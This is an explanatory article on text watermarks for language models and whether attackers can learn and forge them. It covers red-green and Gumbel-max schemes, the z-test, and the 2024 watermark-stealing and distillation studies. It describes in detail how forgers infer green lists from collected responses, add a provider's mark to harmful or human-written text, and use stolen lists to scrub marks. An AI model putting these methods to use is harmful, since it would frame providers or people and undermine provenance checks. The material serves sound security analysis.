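# Non-extractable watermarks for language models: keeping attackers from learning and forging the mark

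## What is a text watermark, and what does a forger gain?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices, set by a secret key, that lets someone attribute a text to the model that wrote it. Readers cannot see the pattern. It lies only in which of several acceptable words the model used, not in a label or hidden characters, so copying the text preserves it. The watermark key is the secret value that determines which word choices count as evidence, and the detector is the procedure that uses the key to decide whether a text carries the pattern.

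*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, discusses two other ways to trace machine-written text. A provider could record everything its model writes and look up suspicious texts, but the record would hold private conversations, and the method fails for models that anyone can download and run. Alternatively, a classifier could tell machine prose from human prose without the provider's help, but nobody can guarantee how often it will mistake human writing for machine writing, and OpenAI retired its own classifier because of its low accuracy. With a watermark, one can calculate the error rate in advance.

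An attacker may be able to forge a watermark even if the key is kept safe. Every text the model produces carries the pattern, and an attacker who collects enough of these texts may learn to write the pattern into other text. Forgery, called "spoofing" in much of the literature, means producing text that the detector attributes to a model that did not write it. A watermark is non-extractable if attackers cannot learn enough from the model's outputs to forge it.

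### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, giving token k the probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i, where l_k is the logit of token k. The system then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

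Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is likely to be "overcast" or "grey", but not "sugary", and ordinary sampling uses a random number to choose between the two likely words. A watermark uses its key to bias or determine such choices. The text still reads as well as before because the candidates were about equally good, but over several hundred choices, the words match the key more often than expected by chance.

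How much the key can influence the choice of token depends on the distribution's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates. After "2 + 2 =", the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the key can change almost nothing. Code, short factual answers and passages the model recites from memory therefore carry a weak mark or none.

### The red-green scheme

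Much of the research on forgery concerns a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed soon after ChatGPT appeared. At each step the generating system does the following:

1. It applies a hash function to the preceding token and the key. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses this number to seed a random number generator, and with the generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
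3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. It applies the softmax function to the altered logits and draws the next token.

The green list changes from one position to the next, so a token that is green after "cold" may be red after "wet". The context width is the number of preceding tokens that enter the hash, which is one in this basic version and several in later variants.

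The constant δ has a large effect only where several tokens are plausible. With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. If γ = 0.25 and a great many tokens are equally likely, the chance of drawing a green token rises from 25% to about 71%. But if one token already has a probability of 99%, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it keeps a probability of about 93% even when it is red and every other token is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version that forbids red tokens. It is easier to analyse but produces worse text, since it would sometimes rule out "Obama" after "Barack".

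Detection needs the text and the key but not the language model. The detector recomputes the green list at every position, counts how many tokens are green, and compares the count with what chance would produce. If L is the number of tokens, someone who writes without knowledge of the lists should hit a green token about γL times, with a variance of Lγ(1−γ). The test statistic measures the excess in standard deviations:

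z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

Suppose γ = 0.25 and a passage of 200 tokens contains 90 green ones, where 50 would be expected by chance. The variance is 200 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5, so the standard deviation is about 6.1, and z = 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. A passage written without the key has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which takes at least 75 green tokens in a passage of this length. That threshold gives a false positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged) of about three in 100,000.

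In their own trial, they used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 to generate texts of 200 tokens. The texts averaged about 160 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts at the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, typically near copies of human writing that the model had memorised.

In the worked example, a forger only has to raise the green share from 25% to 37.5%. Guessing which tokens are green somewhat more accurately than chance is enough to do this, so the forger needs neither the key nor a complete set of green lists. The low false-positive probabilities do not apply to such a text, because they rest on the null hypothesis that the writer had no knowledge of the lists. A z of 6.5 rules out luck, but someone who deliberately imitated the pattern would get the same score.

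Textbook false positive rates need some caution even when nobody is forging. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, point out that many schemes guarantee their false positive rate only on average over all possible keys, while a provider picks one key and keeps it. If nine keys in ten never flag a human text and the tenth flags 10% of them, the average rate is 1%, but the rate for a provider using the tenth key is 10%. Other detectors set their threshold using a sample of ordinary text, so their rate holds only for text that resembles the sample. When Dao and colleagues tested a detector of the kind that Google probably uses, no key they tried met the advertised 1% rate on Python code. A disputed detection therefore has at least three possible explanations: the model wrote the text, chance or bad calibration produced the score, or somebody forged the watermark.

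### Changing only the source of randomness

A second family of schemes leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers used to draw tokens from them. Anthropic traces it to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his method, known as Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the system outputs the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If the u values were truly random, each token would be chosen with probability exactly p, so a single response is distributed just as it would be without the watermark. Researchers call such schemes distortion-free. The chosen tokens tend to have a high u, however, and a detector with the key can recompute those values and add up −log(1−u) over the text. Text unrelated to the key scores about 1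 per token, so 200 tokens give a sum near 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Watermarked text with enough entropy scores well above that. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is as unpredictable to them as ever, but anyone who knows pi can check the record of moves afterwards. The guarantee covers only one response at a time. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that a fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike than they would otherwise be. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text belongs to this family in its standard form and picks each token through a keyed tournament among candidates.

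### Forgery, removal and the motives for forgery

Removal and forgery are easy to confuse because both attacks aim to fool the watermark detector. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) separates them by goal. In removal, also called scrubbing, the attacker alters text that the model wrote until the detector no longer flags it. In forgery, the attacker wants the detector to flag text that the model did not write.

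A student who removes the mark from an essay escapes detection, but positive results on other texts remain as reliable as before, whereas forgery makes positive results less reliable. A watermark that resists one attack doesn't necessarily resist the other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that an attacker who knows the hard version of their scheme completely and changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 still leaves a z-score of about 6.3, and that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. These figures measure robustness to editing, but they don't indicate how many texts an attacker would have to study before being able to write green tokens at will.

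A forger's most obvious target is the provider. Jovanović and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a poorly safeguarded model to write harmful text and adds another company's watermark to it, so that the text incriminates that company. According to Zhao and colleagues, one use of watermarks is to help prove whether harmful content attributed to a model really came from it. This makes a forgery more damaging, because a provider that has told the public to trust its watermark will find it hard to disown a text that carries it.

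A forger can also make a person's own writing look machine-written. If someone rewrites a person's essay or report so that it carries the mark and circulates that version, the detector will support a charge that a machine wrote it. Schools already bring such charges, and some have ended in court. Money may also be at stake. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that under current US Copyright Office guidance, output created solely from text prompts is not eligible for copyright, and that a watermark could become part of the evidence in a dispute over authorship.

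This second motive for forgery is weaker because a malicious person can often achieve the same goal without it. Anyone with an account can have a model translate or rewrite another person's text, and the result carries a genuine mark. Forgery helps an attacker most when the model would refuse to produce the text or when the attacker needs particular wording, so it threatens the provider more than the author.

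Forging a watermark that identifies customers can frame a particular user, which is worse than attributing text to the wrong model. Multi-bit schemes encode a short message in the text, rather than only marking it as watermarked, and that message may be a customer's identity. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could also identify customers without a message, by giving each one a separate key and checking which key matches. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside experiment can settle this claim, because people without the keys can't distinguish text marked with one shared key from text marked with many separate keys.

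Finally, forgery undermines detection itself. Jovanović and colleagues observe that forgery at scale nullifies the value of the watermark. This can happen even if most detections are genuine. Once people know that forging is easy, someone who did use the model to write something harmful can respond to a correct detection by saying that somebody else planted the mark, and neither the text nor the z-score will disprove that claim.

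### Watermarks in use

For several years, these worries were about prototypes. When Jovanović and colleagues published their work in 2024, they knew of no deployed text watermark that anybody could abuse. Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since that year, and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way. About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) defined reliability partly by how hard a mark is to learn and forge.

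Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with European law. The company applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists marked models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On some older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the sampling settings.

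According to Anthropic, a detected mark means that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if the ideas were someone else's. Light proofreading may change too few words for the mark to be detected. The absence of a mark proves even less, since the passage may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or another company's model may have written it under a different key. Anthropic's help page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and gives two examples, one in which Claude was not the original author and one in which somebody changed the content after Claude had processed it. Claude handled the text in both cases, so neither covers forgery, in which Claude never handled the text.

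Anthropic offers its detector in private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected enterprises that must check their own Claude output under the Act. Keeping the detector from the general public makes it harder for an attacker to test forgeries before using them. But a forger would most like to deceive police officers, editors and universities, who are among those offered access.

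OpenAI joined in October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, draws on both families. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as combining the red-green idea with the unbiased sampling of the Gumbel-max method. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, let API customers anywhere switch the mark on, and restrict the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The 17% figure in Rijo's title concerns removing the mark,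 not how hard it is to forge.

Outsiders can say little about how well these deployments would resist a forger, because the companies do not disclose their settings. Anthropic, for example, has not published the context width of Claude's watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined the more basic question of whether an auditor without the key can tell that Claude's output is watermarked. A published test for red-green patterns found nothing in ten initial configurations on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice that depended on the preceding digits, but the planned verdict was inconclusive because the model refused some prompts more often than others, which skewed the sample. These results do not show that the watermark is hard to learn, because the test checks only a few contrived contexts, while a forger can collect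 thousands of ordinary responses. In a controlled experiment on an open model, Desyatirikov showed that one small implementation choice can hide an active watermark from the published test while leaving the mark in other text.

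## What does it mean for a watermark to be non-extractable?

Whether a watermark is hard to learn depends on what the attacker has to work with and what counts as having learned it. Few papers call this property "non-extractability". Souverain (2025) uses the term in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, an attempt to turn the requirements of the EU's AI Act into criteria that engineers can test. The Act requires marking methods to be robust, among other things, and Souverain interprets this to mean that a mark should be non-erasable, to guard against removal, and non-extractable, to guard against forgery. Souverain compares families of watermarks by these criteria, but does not say how many outputs an attacker may study or how often a forgery must succeed before a mark counts as extractable.

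Most researchers use terms other than "non-extractable", and these terms are not interchangeable. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses "spoofing" to mean forgery. Jovanović and colleagues use "watermark stealing" for learning the watermark, the step before forgery. "Unforgeability" is a cryptographic guarantee against any forgery, whether or not the forger has learned anything. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) treats robustness and security as close but different concepts, citing a 2005 paper, and suggests that forgery may be a more serious problem than removal.

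### The criterion as a game

Cryptographers define a security property by describing a game between an attacker and the owner of a system, and then limiting how often the attacker may win. A suitable game for non-extractability has four steps:

1. The provider draws a watermark key at random and keeps it secret. Everything else about the scheme is public, including the hash function, the context width, γ and δ.
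2. The attacker sends prompts to the watermarked model and collects the responses, choosing later prompts in the light of earlier answers. The attacker may also use whatever other resources the claim allows.
3. The attacker loses access to the model and the detector, receives a new subject, and submits a text about it.
4. The attacker wins if the detector flags the text and the model did not produce it.

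An attacker who has learned nothing about the watermark still wins with probability equal to the detector's false positive rate. A watermark is non-extractable against attackers with given resources if none of them can win appreciably more often than that.

The first step follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Jovanović and colleagues adopt it for the same purpose. A provider can keep its settings secret, as Anthropic does with its context width, and this may slow an attacker down. But a claim that depends on secret settings can fail even while the key is safe, because code leaks and employees change jobs. Google has also published an implementation of its text watermark, as Zhao and colleagues note.

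The third step separates learning the mark from using it, as Jovanović and colleagues also do. Their attacker makes one initial set of queries and can then write any number of marked texts without querying the model again. They also require each forgery to answer a particular prompt, which is much harder than producing any text that scores well.

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, define "did not produce" using an imaginary ledger that records every prompt and response. A false positive is a flagged text that the ledger gives no grounds for attributing to the model. They use the ledger as the standard of truth for judging a detector that has only a key, and do not want providers to keep such a record.

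Even a perfect ledger of a model's outputs does not settle every case, because anyone can ask the model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*. The page will then be in the ledger, though nobody would say that the model wrote it. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a text chosen before the conversation began should almost never count as the model's own, whatever prompts the attacker uses. To meet this requirement, the attribution rule has to disregard passages that the model was nearly certain to produce. Red-green and Gumbel-max watermarks already come close to doing this, because near-certain tokens carry almost no mark.

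### What the attacker has to work with

A claim of non-extractability means little unless it states the attacker's resources, starting with the number of queries. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) observed in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that earlier proofs covered only a single response to a single prompt, although even well-meaning users send many prompts and adjust each one to the last answer. They were concerned with whether the mark survives editing, but the gap matters at least as much for forgery, since a forger learns by comparing many responses. Theoretical papers usually allow any number of queries polynomial in the key length. Red-green watermarks have no such proof, so a claim about them needs to give a specific number of responses generated under the same key. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish an attacker who can query the model from one who only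 has texts that other people obtained.

Attackers also differ in their access to the detector. Jovanović and colleagues consider an attacker with no access and one who can submit any text and receive a yes or no. They leave out detectors that return the exact z-score, because the scores would directly expose the lists. If swapping one token for another raises the score, the new token is probably green. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) also considers an attacker who holds the verification key, as everyone would if a provider published it so that anyone could check texts. In a red-green scheme the detector and the generator use the same key, so publishing it would reveal the lists in full. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their detectors, so most attackers have no access, but a dishonest user whom the company has approved would.

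The attacker also benefits from seeing how the model writes without the watermark. If a word follows "cold" much more often in marked text than in unmarked text, it is probably green after "cold". Without the comparison, the attacker can't tell a green word from one that is merely common. Jovanović and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that large collections of ChatGPT and Claude responses from before any watermark were already available. An API with an optional watermark, such as the one OpenAI planned, would supply both kinds of text from the same model. An attacker with neither source can use another model's answers to the same prompts as a rough baseline.

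Finally, the attacker needs a model to generate text. Jovanović and colleagues assume an auxiliary model, an ordinary open model that the attacker runs privately and whose token choices the attacker can adjust. Anyone can download one, so a claim that assumes the attacker has no such model is weak. Zhao and colleagues list other capabilities the attacker might have, including access to the watermarked model's internal parameters and the ability to generate text under keys of the attacker's own choosing. If the algorithm is public, the attacker can generate text under chosen keys by running it on an open model.

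Suppose an attacker has an open model and 20,000 responses generated under one key, but no access to the detector or to unmarked text from the provider's model. A claim with these details might be that a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 will identify at most 1% of the attacker's 400-token forgeries as watermarked. An experiment could refute that claim, whereas "our watermark is hard to steal" is too vague to test. The claim should also include a standard of quality for the forgeries, since a nonsensical string of green tokens would pass the detector even though readers would see that it was meaningless.

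### The key, the rule, an imitator or a single forgery

The attacker's most complete success would be to recover the watermark key. They could then compute the green list after any context, even one that never appeared in the collected responses, and mark text as strongly as the provider does. Zhao and colleagues consider recovering the key significantly harder than forging or removing the mark, and stress that neither requires the key. If the hash function is a good cryptographic one, there is no practical way to work out the key from its outputs, and a 128-bit key has too many possible values to try them all.

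An attacker can do without the key by building an approximate table of the rule. Jovanović and colleagues use a scoring function as the table. Given a token and the tokens before it, the function returns the attacker's confidence that the token is green in that position. The attacker computes these scores by comparing how often tokens occur in marked and unmarked text, and never tries to guess the key. The table is always incomplete and partly wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context width of one, there are 2.5 billion combinations of context and token, and most of them will never appear in the sample. But ordinary prose uses a small fraction of them over and over.

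The attacker may not even need an explicit table. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes watermark distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a watermarked one until the student produces the mark unaided. Whatever the student learns about the rule is spread through its parameters, and the attacker never has to read it. Open models could legitimately use this method to mark their own text even though their users control how tokens are drawn. An attacker could also use it to generate damaging text that carries another model's mark. Gu and colleagues found that students learned the stronger watermarks readily. Weaker ones were harder to learn and took more training text, but the students' output still had noticeably lower p-values than unmarked text.

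An attacker can sometimes forge text without learning the watermark, for instance by changing a few words in a genuine output while keeping the mark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) describes simple spoofing attacks that exploit features designers add on purpose, such as public access to the detector.

Keeping the key secret only prevents its theft. A watermark must influence the published text to be detectable, so every marked text contains some evidence about the watermarking rule. In a red-green scheme with a fixed key, the green list after a given context is always the same, so this evidence accumulates across texts. Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because seeing thousands of signed messages doesn't help someone forge a signature on a new one.

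### How much of the rule a forger needs

For the red-green scheme, the z-test itself shows how incomplete a forger's table can be. If z* is the detector's threshold, a text of L tokens passes when its share of green tokens reaches

γ + z*·√(γ(1−γ)/L)

Take γ = 0.25 and L = 400. Chance alone gives 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. A false positive rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to z* = 3.09, so the text needs about 127 green tokens, or 32%. For a rate of one in 1,000,000, z* is 4.75, and the text needs about 141 green tokens, or 35%. These figures are a calculation from the z-test, not the result of an experiment. They use the normal approximation, and an exact binomial calculation would raise the counts by only a few tokens. The same formula gives the required share for other lengths:

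| Length of text | Green share needed at 1 false positive in 1,000 | Green share needed at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 38% | 46% |
| 400 tokens | 32% | 35% |
| 1,600 tokens | 28% | 30% |

Suppose the forger's table reliably gives a suitable green token at some positions, and 25% of the tokens everywhere else are green by chance. In a text of 400 tokens, the forger reaches the 32% threshold on average by knowing a green token at about 9% of positions, and the 35% threshold at about 14%. A text that reaches the threshold only on average will fail about half the time. To succeed 19 times in 20, the forger would need to know a green token at roughly 13% of positions for the 32% threshold and 18% for the 35% threshold. Real tables consist of uncertain guesses, so they must cover more positions to have the same effect, and the green token must also fit the sentence. Still, a forger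 who doesn't know most of the rule can pass a test that an uninformed writer would fail 999,999 times in a million.

A stricter threshold is therefore a weak defence. For a text of 400 tokens, making false positives a thousand times rarer raises the share of green tokens a forger must reach by less than four percentage points, and it also makes the detector miss more genuine watermarked texts. Longer texts are easier both to detect and to forge, because even a slight excess of green tokens is statistically significant in a long enough text.

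### Soundness and unforgeability

Watermark designers usually prove soundness, which means that the detector will almost never flag a fixed text if the key is drawn at random. A text is fixed if nothing about the key influenced its writer. Lin and colleagues point out that someone attacking soundness therefore can't see any watermarked responses or test any texts with the detector, since both depend on the key, whereas someone trying to remove the mark may do both repeatedly. This difference made sense when watermarks were mainly meant to tell honest human writing from machine writing, because an honest writer has no reason to match a random key. A company that filters its model's output from its training data can also tolerate losing a few human texts by mistake. But soundness is too weak for holding a provider responsible for harmful text, because someone may have forged the mark after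 studying thousands of the provider's responses.

Soundness does not fully protect honest people either. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who thoroughly rewrites a model's answer, producing text that is the user's own work but is not independent of the key. They add that even people who write everything themselves may pick up habits of phrasing from the machine text around them. Song and Shahabi similarly argue that nobody can realistically avoid all contact with watermarked models.

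The definition of unforgeability assumes that the attacker has access to the model's responses. In the strictest version, which Zhao and colleagues set out, the attacker wins by producing any flagged text that is not word for word one of those responses. No watermark that tolerates editing can satisfy this. If the model writes an answer of 400 tokens and the attacker replaces one of them, then with a context width of one, the change affects the colour of at most two tokens, the new one and the next, whose green list depends on the new one. The detector still flags the edited text, which is not identical to any response, so it counts as a forgery under the strict definition. One solution, according to Zhao and colleagues, is to run two separate checks, a tolerant one for detecting machine text and a strict one for attributing it to a provider.

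Lin and colleagues keep a single check and change what counts as a forgery. In their definition, the attacker's text must be far from every response that the attacker has seen. They fix a test of closeness, for example that two passages of equal length differ in no more than a certain share of positions, and a passage length ℓ. A watermark is unforgeable if every efficient attacker who submits a text t satisfies

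Pr[the detector flags t, and no passage of length ℓ in t is close to any response the attacker received] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. The attacker may query both the model and the detector. The definition includes a passage length to allow for partial copying, because a student who pastes a page of the model's text into an essay has not forged the mark on that page. Flagged texts that resemble no genuine output may still exist under this definition, but an efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of finding one.

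With this definition and robustness to editing, the detector flags a text if, and essentially only if, part of it closely resembles something the model wrote. Without the condition "far from every observed output", the two properties would contradict each other. The drawback is that a text with one malicious change, such as an added "not", doesn't count as a forgery because it is still close to a genuine response.

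A watermark that is unforgeable in this sense also prevents useful extraction. An attacker with a good enough table or a well-trained student model could write about a subject that never came up in the collected responses. The detector would flag that text even though it was far from all of those responses, so the attacker would have broken unforgeability. This argument rules out only knowledge that helps the attacker write marked text. If the verification key is public, for example, the attacker can recognise the mark without being able to produce it.

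A watermark can be non-extractable and still be open to forgery. An attacker who knows nothing about the rule but has unlimited yes-or-no access to a detector can submit unrelated drafts until one is flagged as watermarked. If the detector's false positive rate is one in 1,000, this takes about a thousand attempts on average. A detector whose false positive rate stays fixed at that level therefore cannot meet Lin and colleagues' definition, however well the scheme hides its rule.

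Lowering the false positive rate does not close the gap entirely. Song and Shahabi analyse a scheme based on pseudorandom codes. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish its output from the unwatermarked model's. By the reasoning of Zhao and colleagues, this makes it impossible to learn the keys from the output, but Song and Shahabi show that attackers who can query the model and the detector can still cause false positives. Lin and colleagues explain how. The scheme steers each passage towards a hidden codeword, a random-looking string that the detector can recognise despite some errors. The text can't match the codeword exactly, because the model's word probabilities restrict which words it can use. When the mismatch is large, another text can be close enough to the codeword for the detector to flag it while being very different from everything the model wrote.

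## How does the secret leak through watermarked text?

A red-green watermark, unlike a scheme based on pseudorandom codes, makes some words more frequent than they would otherwise be, so anyone with enough watermarked text can identify those words by counting.

### How repetition exposes a green list

In the basic red-green scheme, the system uses the same green list every time the model has just written "very". If "good" is on that list, it becomes more likely to follow "very" in every response to every customer until the provider changes the key. A single response doesn't reveal this, because people write "very good" anyway, but over thousands of responses the phrase appears more often than it would in unwatermarked text.

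An attacker who has seen a context about 100 times can make a decent guess about whether a fairly common next word is green. Suppose that γ = 0.25, δ = 2, and the green tokens would together hold a quarter of the probability without the watermark. The watermark then multiplies each green token's probability by e² / (1 + 0.25(e² − 1)), or about 2.85, and each red token's by 1 / (1 + 0.25(e² − 1)), or about 0.39. If "good" follows "very" 4% of the time in ordinary text, 100 occurrences of "very" should include about four of "very good". In watermarked text, the expected number is about 11 if "good" is green and one or two if it is red. Ordinary text would produce 11 or more only about twice in 1,000 tries. For a word that normally follows "very" once in 1,000 times, the attacker would need a few thousand occurrences of "very" to be as confident.

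The attacker has to sort the words by context before counting them. At width 1, "good" is green after about a quarter of all preceding tokens and red after the rest. Its overall frequency hardly changes because the gains and losses cancel out (0.25 × 2.85 + 0.75 × 0.39 is almost exactly 1), so the bias shows only in how often it follows particular words. With a single fixed list, "good" is green everywhere or red everywhere, so nothing cancels and a plain word count reveals the bias.

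### Context width and the habits of language

Many of these experiments use Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With this vocabulary, the scheme has one green list at context width 0, 32,000 at width 1, and about 3 × 10¹³ at width 3. The table compares these numbers with a sample of 24 million tokens, the most that 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens can contain.

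| Context width | Possible contexts | Average sightings of each context in 24 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 million |
| 1 | 32,000 | 750 |
| 2 | about 1 billion | 0.02 |
| 3 | about 3 × 10¹³ | less than one in a million |

If all contexts were equally common, a width of 3 would be ample protection. The whole sample would contain only about nine pairs of matching three-token contexts, and two occurrences of a context are too few to estimate a frequency.

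The average in the table includes trillions of three-token sequences that no model will ever write because they are gibberish. Phrases such as "one of the" and "in order to" appear far more often than that average. If "one of the" accounted for one three-token sequence in 5,000, the sample would contain it 4,800 times, enough to sort even uncommon words into green and red.

The forger also writes in ordinary language, so the forged text will contain many of the stock phrases that the sample covers best. The phrases that leak the most are very common ones that many different words can follow, such as "one of the". A common phrase like "as well" leaks little, because the next word is so often "as" that the watermark can barely affect it.

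Some developers train a red-green pattern into a model as a fingerprint, to prove later that a copy is theirs. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes an attack that learns the red and green lists only for contexts that are common English words. Comparing token frequencies in marked and ordinary text was enough to separate many green tokens from red ones, and the attacker could then suppress the fingerprint.

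### The 2024 stealing study

Researchers knew about the leak before anyone had shown that it mattered in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues forged the basic scheme's mark in 2023, but Jovanović and colleagues describe that result as a proof of concept, because someone wrote the text by hand after querying a small model, and the approach does not work on chat models. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues automated the process and tried it on five red-green schemes.

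In their main experiments, the attacker could only send prompts and read the answers, with no key, no access to the detector and no unmarked text from the target model. The researchers collected 30,000 responses from watermarked Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. A different open model, usually Mistral-7B, wrote new texts of about 450 tokens in answer to prompts from other datasets. A forgery counted as a success only if a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10.

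The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on creative writing prompts and harmful requests. Each range covers both kinds of prompt and both watermarked models.

| Scheme | What determines the green list, besides the key | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | nothing (one fixed list) | 79–85% |
| Basic scheme, hard version | 1 preceding token | 89–97% |
| Basic scheme | 1 preceding token | 82–96% |
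| SelfHash | 3 preceding tokens and the candidate token | 81–87% |
| Sum | 3 preceding tokens | 54–77% |

The study's best-known figure, "over 80%", is an average for SelfHash. The result was surprising because SelfHash's designers had recommended it as the best variant and other researchers had thought it safe from forgery. It nominally has even more contexts than a scheme of width 3, since the candidate token also enters the hash. But SelfHash uses only the smallest of the four tokens' hash values, so that editing one word usually leaves the list unchanged. A candidate's colour therefore depends only on the candidate and whichever of the four tokens has the smallest value. With 32,000 tokens, this reduces the 10¹⁸ possible combinations to about a billion, the number of context-token pairs in a scheme of width 1.

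An attacker who notices this can learn from part of a context, because the one token that matters recurs constantly even though a particular sequence of three may never recur. When Jovanović and colleagues removed this feature from their method, average success against SelfHash fell from around 80% to below 50%. The Sum variant, in which all three preceding tokens matter, was harder to forge. Across other attacking models and kinds of prompt, forgeries of its mark succeeded between 22% and 90% of the time, so a real width of 3 made forgery less reliable but did not prevent it.

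Success against SelfHash levelled off at around 10,000 responses, or about $14 at the same prices, so the attack did not need the full 30,000. The results changed little when the attacker had unmarked text from the target model or when the key was different. When the attacker could submit five drafts to the detector and keep the best one, nearly every attempt succeeded.

Forging the mark on harmful text could damage the provider's reputation. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model refused every harmful request, whereas Mistral-7B refused only 4%. The attacker learned the mark from Llama's harmless answers and had Mistral write harmful ones that carried it, with no drop in the success rate. The researchers also used a paraphrasing model to add the mark to existing unmarked texts, and succeeded at least 74% of the time. An attacker would need to do this to make another person's essay look machine-written.

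Knowing the lists also helps an attacker remove the mark, because a paraphraser can avoid words that are probably green. An ordinary paraphraser almost never removed the SelfHash mark from texts of about 1,000 tokens, but one that used the stolen information succeeded over 80% of the time. An attacker who has learned the lists can therefore often remove the mark as well as forge it, although designers had assumed that accepting some risk of forgery would give them a mark that survives editing.

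The watermarks in the experiment used δ = 4, which favoured the attacker. This setting multiplies the weight of a green token by about 55, while the δ of 2 in the earlier examples multiplies it by only about 7. A stronger mark produces a larger excess of green tokens, which makes it easier to detect in short texts but also easier to learn.

In MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who was not involved in the study, said the findings called for caution about using such detectors on a large scale. Jovanović was milder in the same article, saying of watermarks, "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful."

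### Learning the mark by training a model on it

Instead of counting, an attacker can also train a language model on the watermarked text. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. If "good" follows "very" too often in the training text, the model learns to write "very good" too often as well. It picks up the watermark as it would an author's favourite expressions, so the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme produced the text.

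In their 2023 study of watermark distillation, Gu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B generate 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens. They trained an unmarked copy of the model on these samples, then used the median p-value to measure how strongly its output carried the mark. The p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high, so unmarked text has a median of 0.5.

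| Scheme | Median p-value, original watermark | Median p-value, student model |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green, fixed list, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Red-green, width 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Red-green, width 1, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
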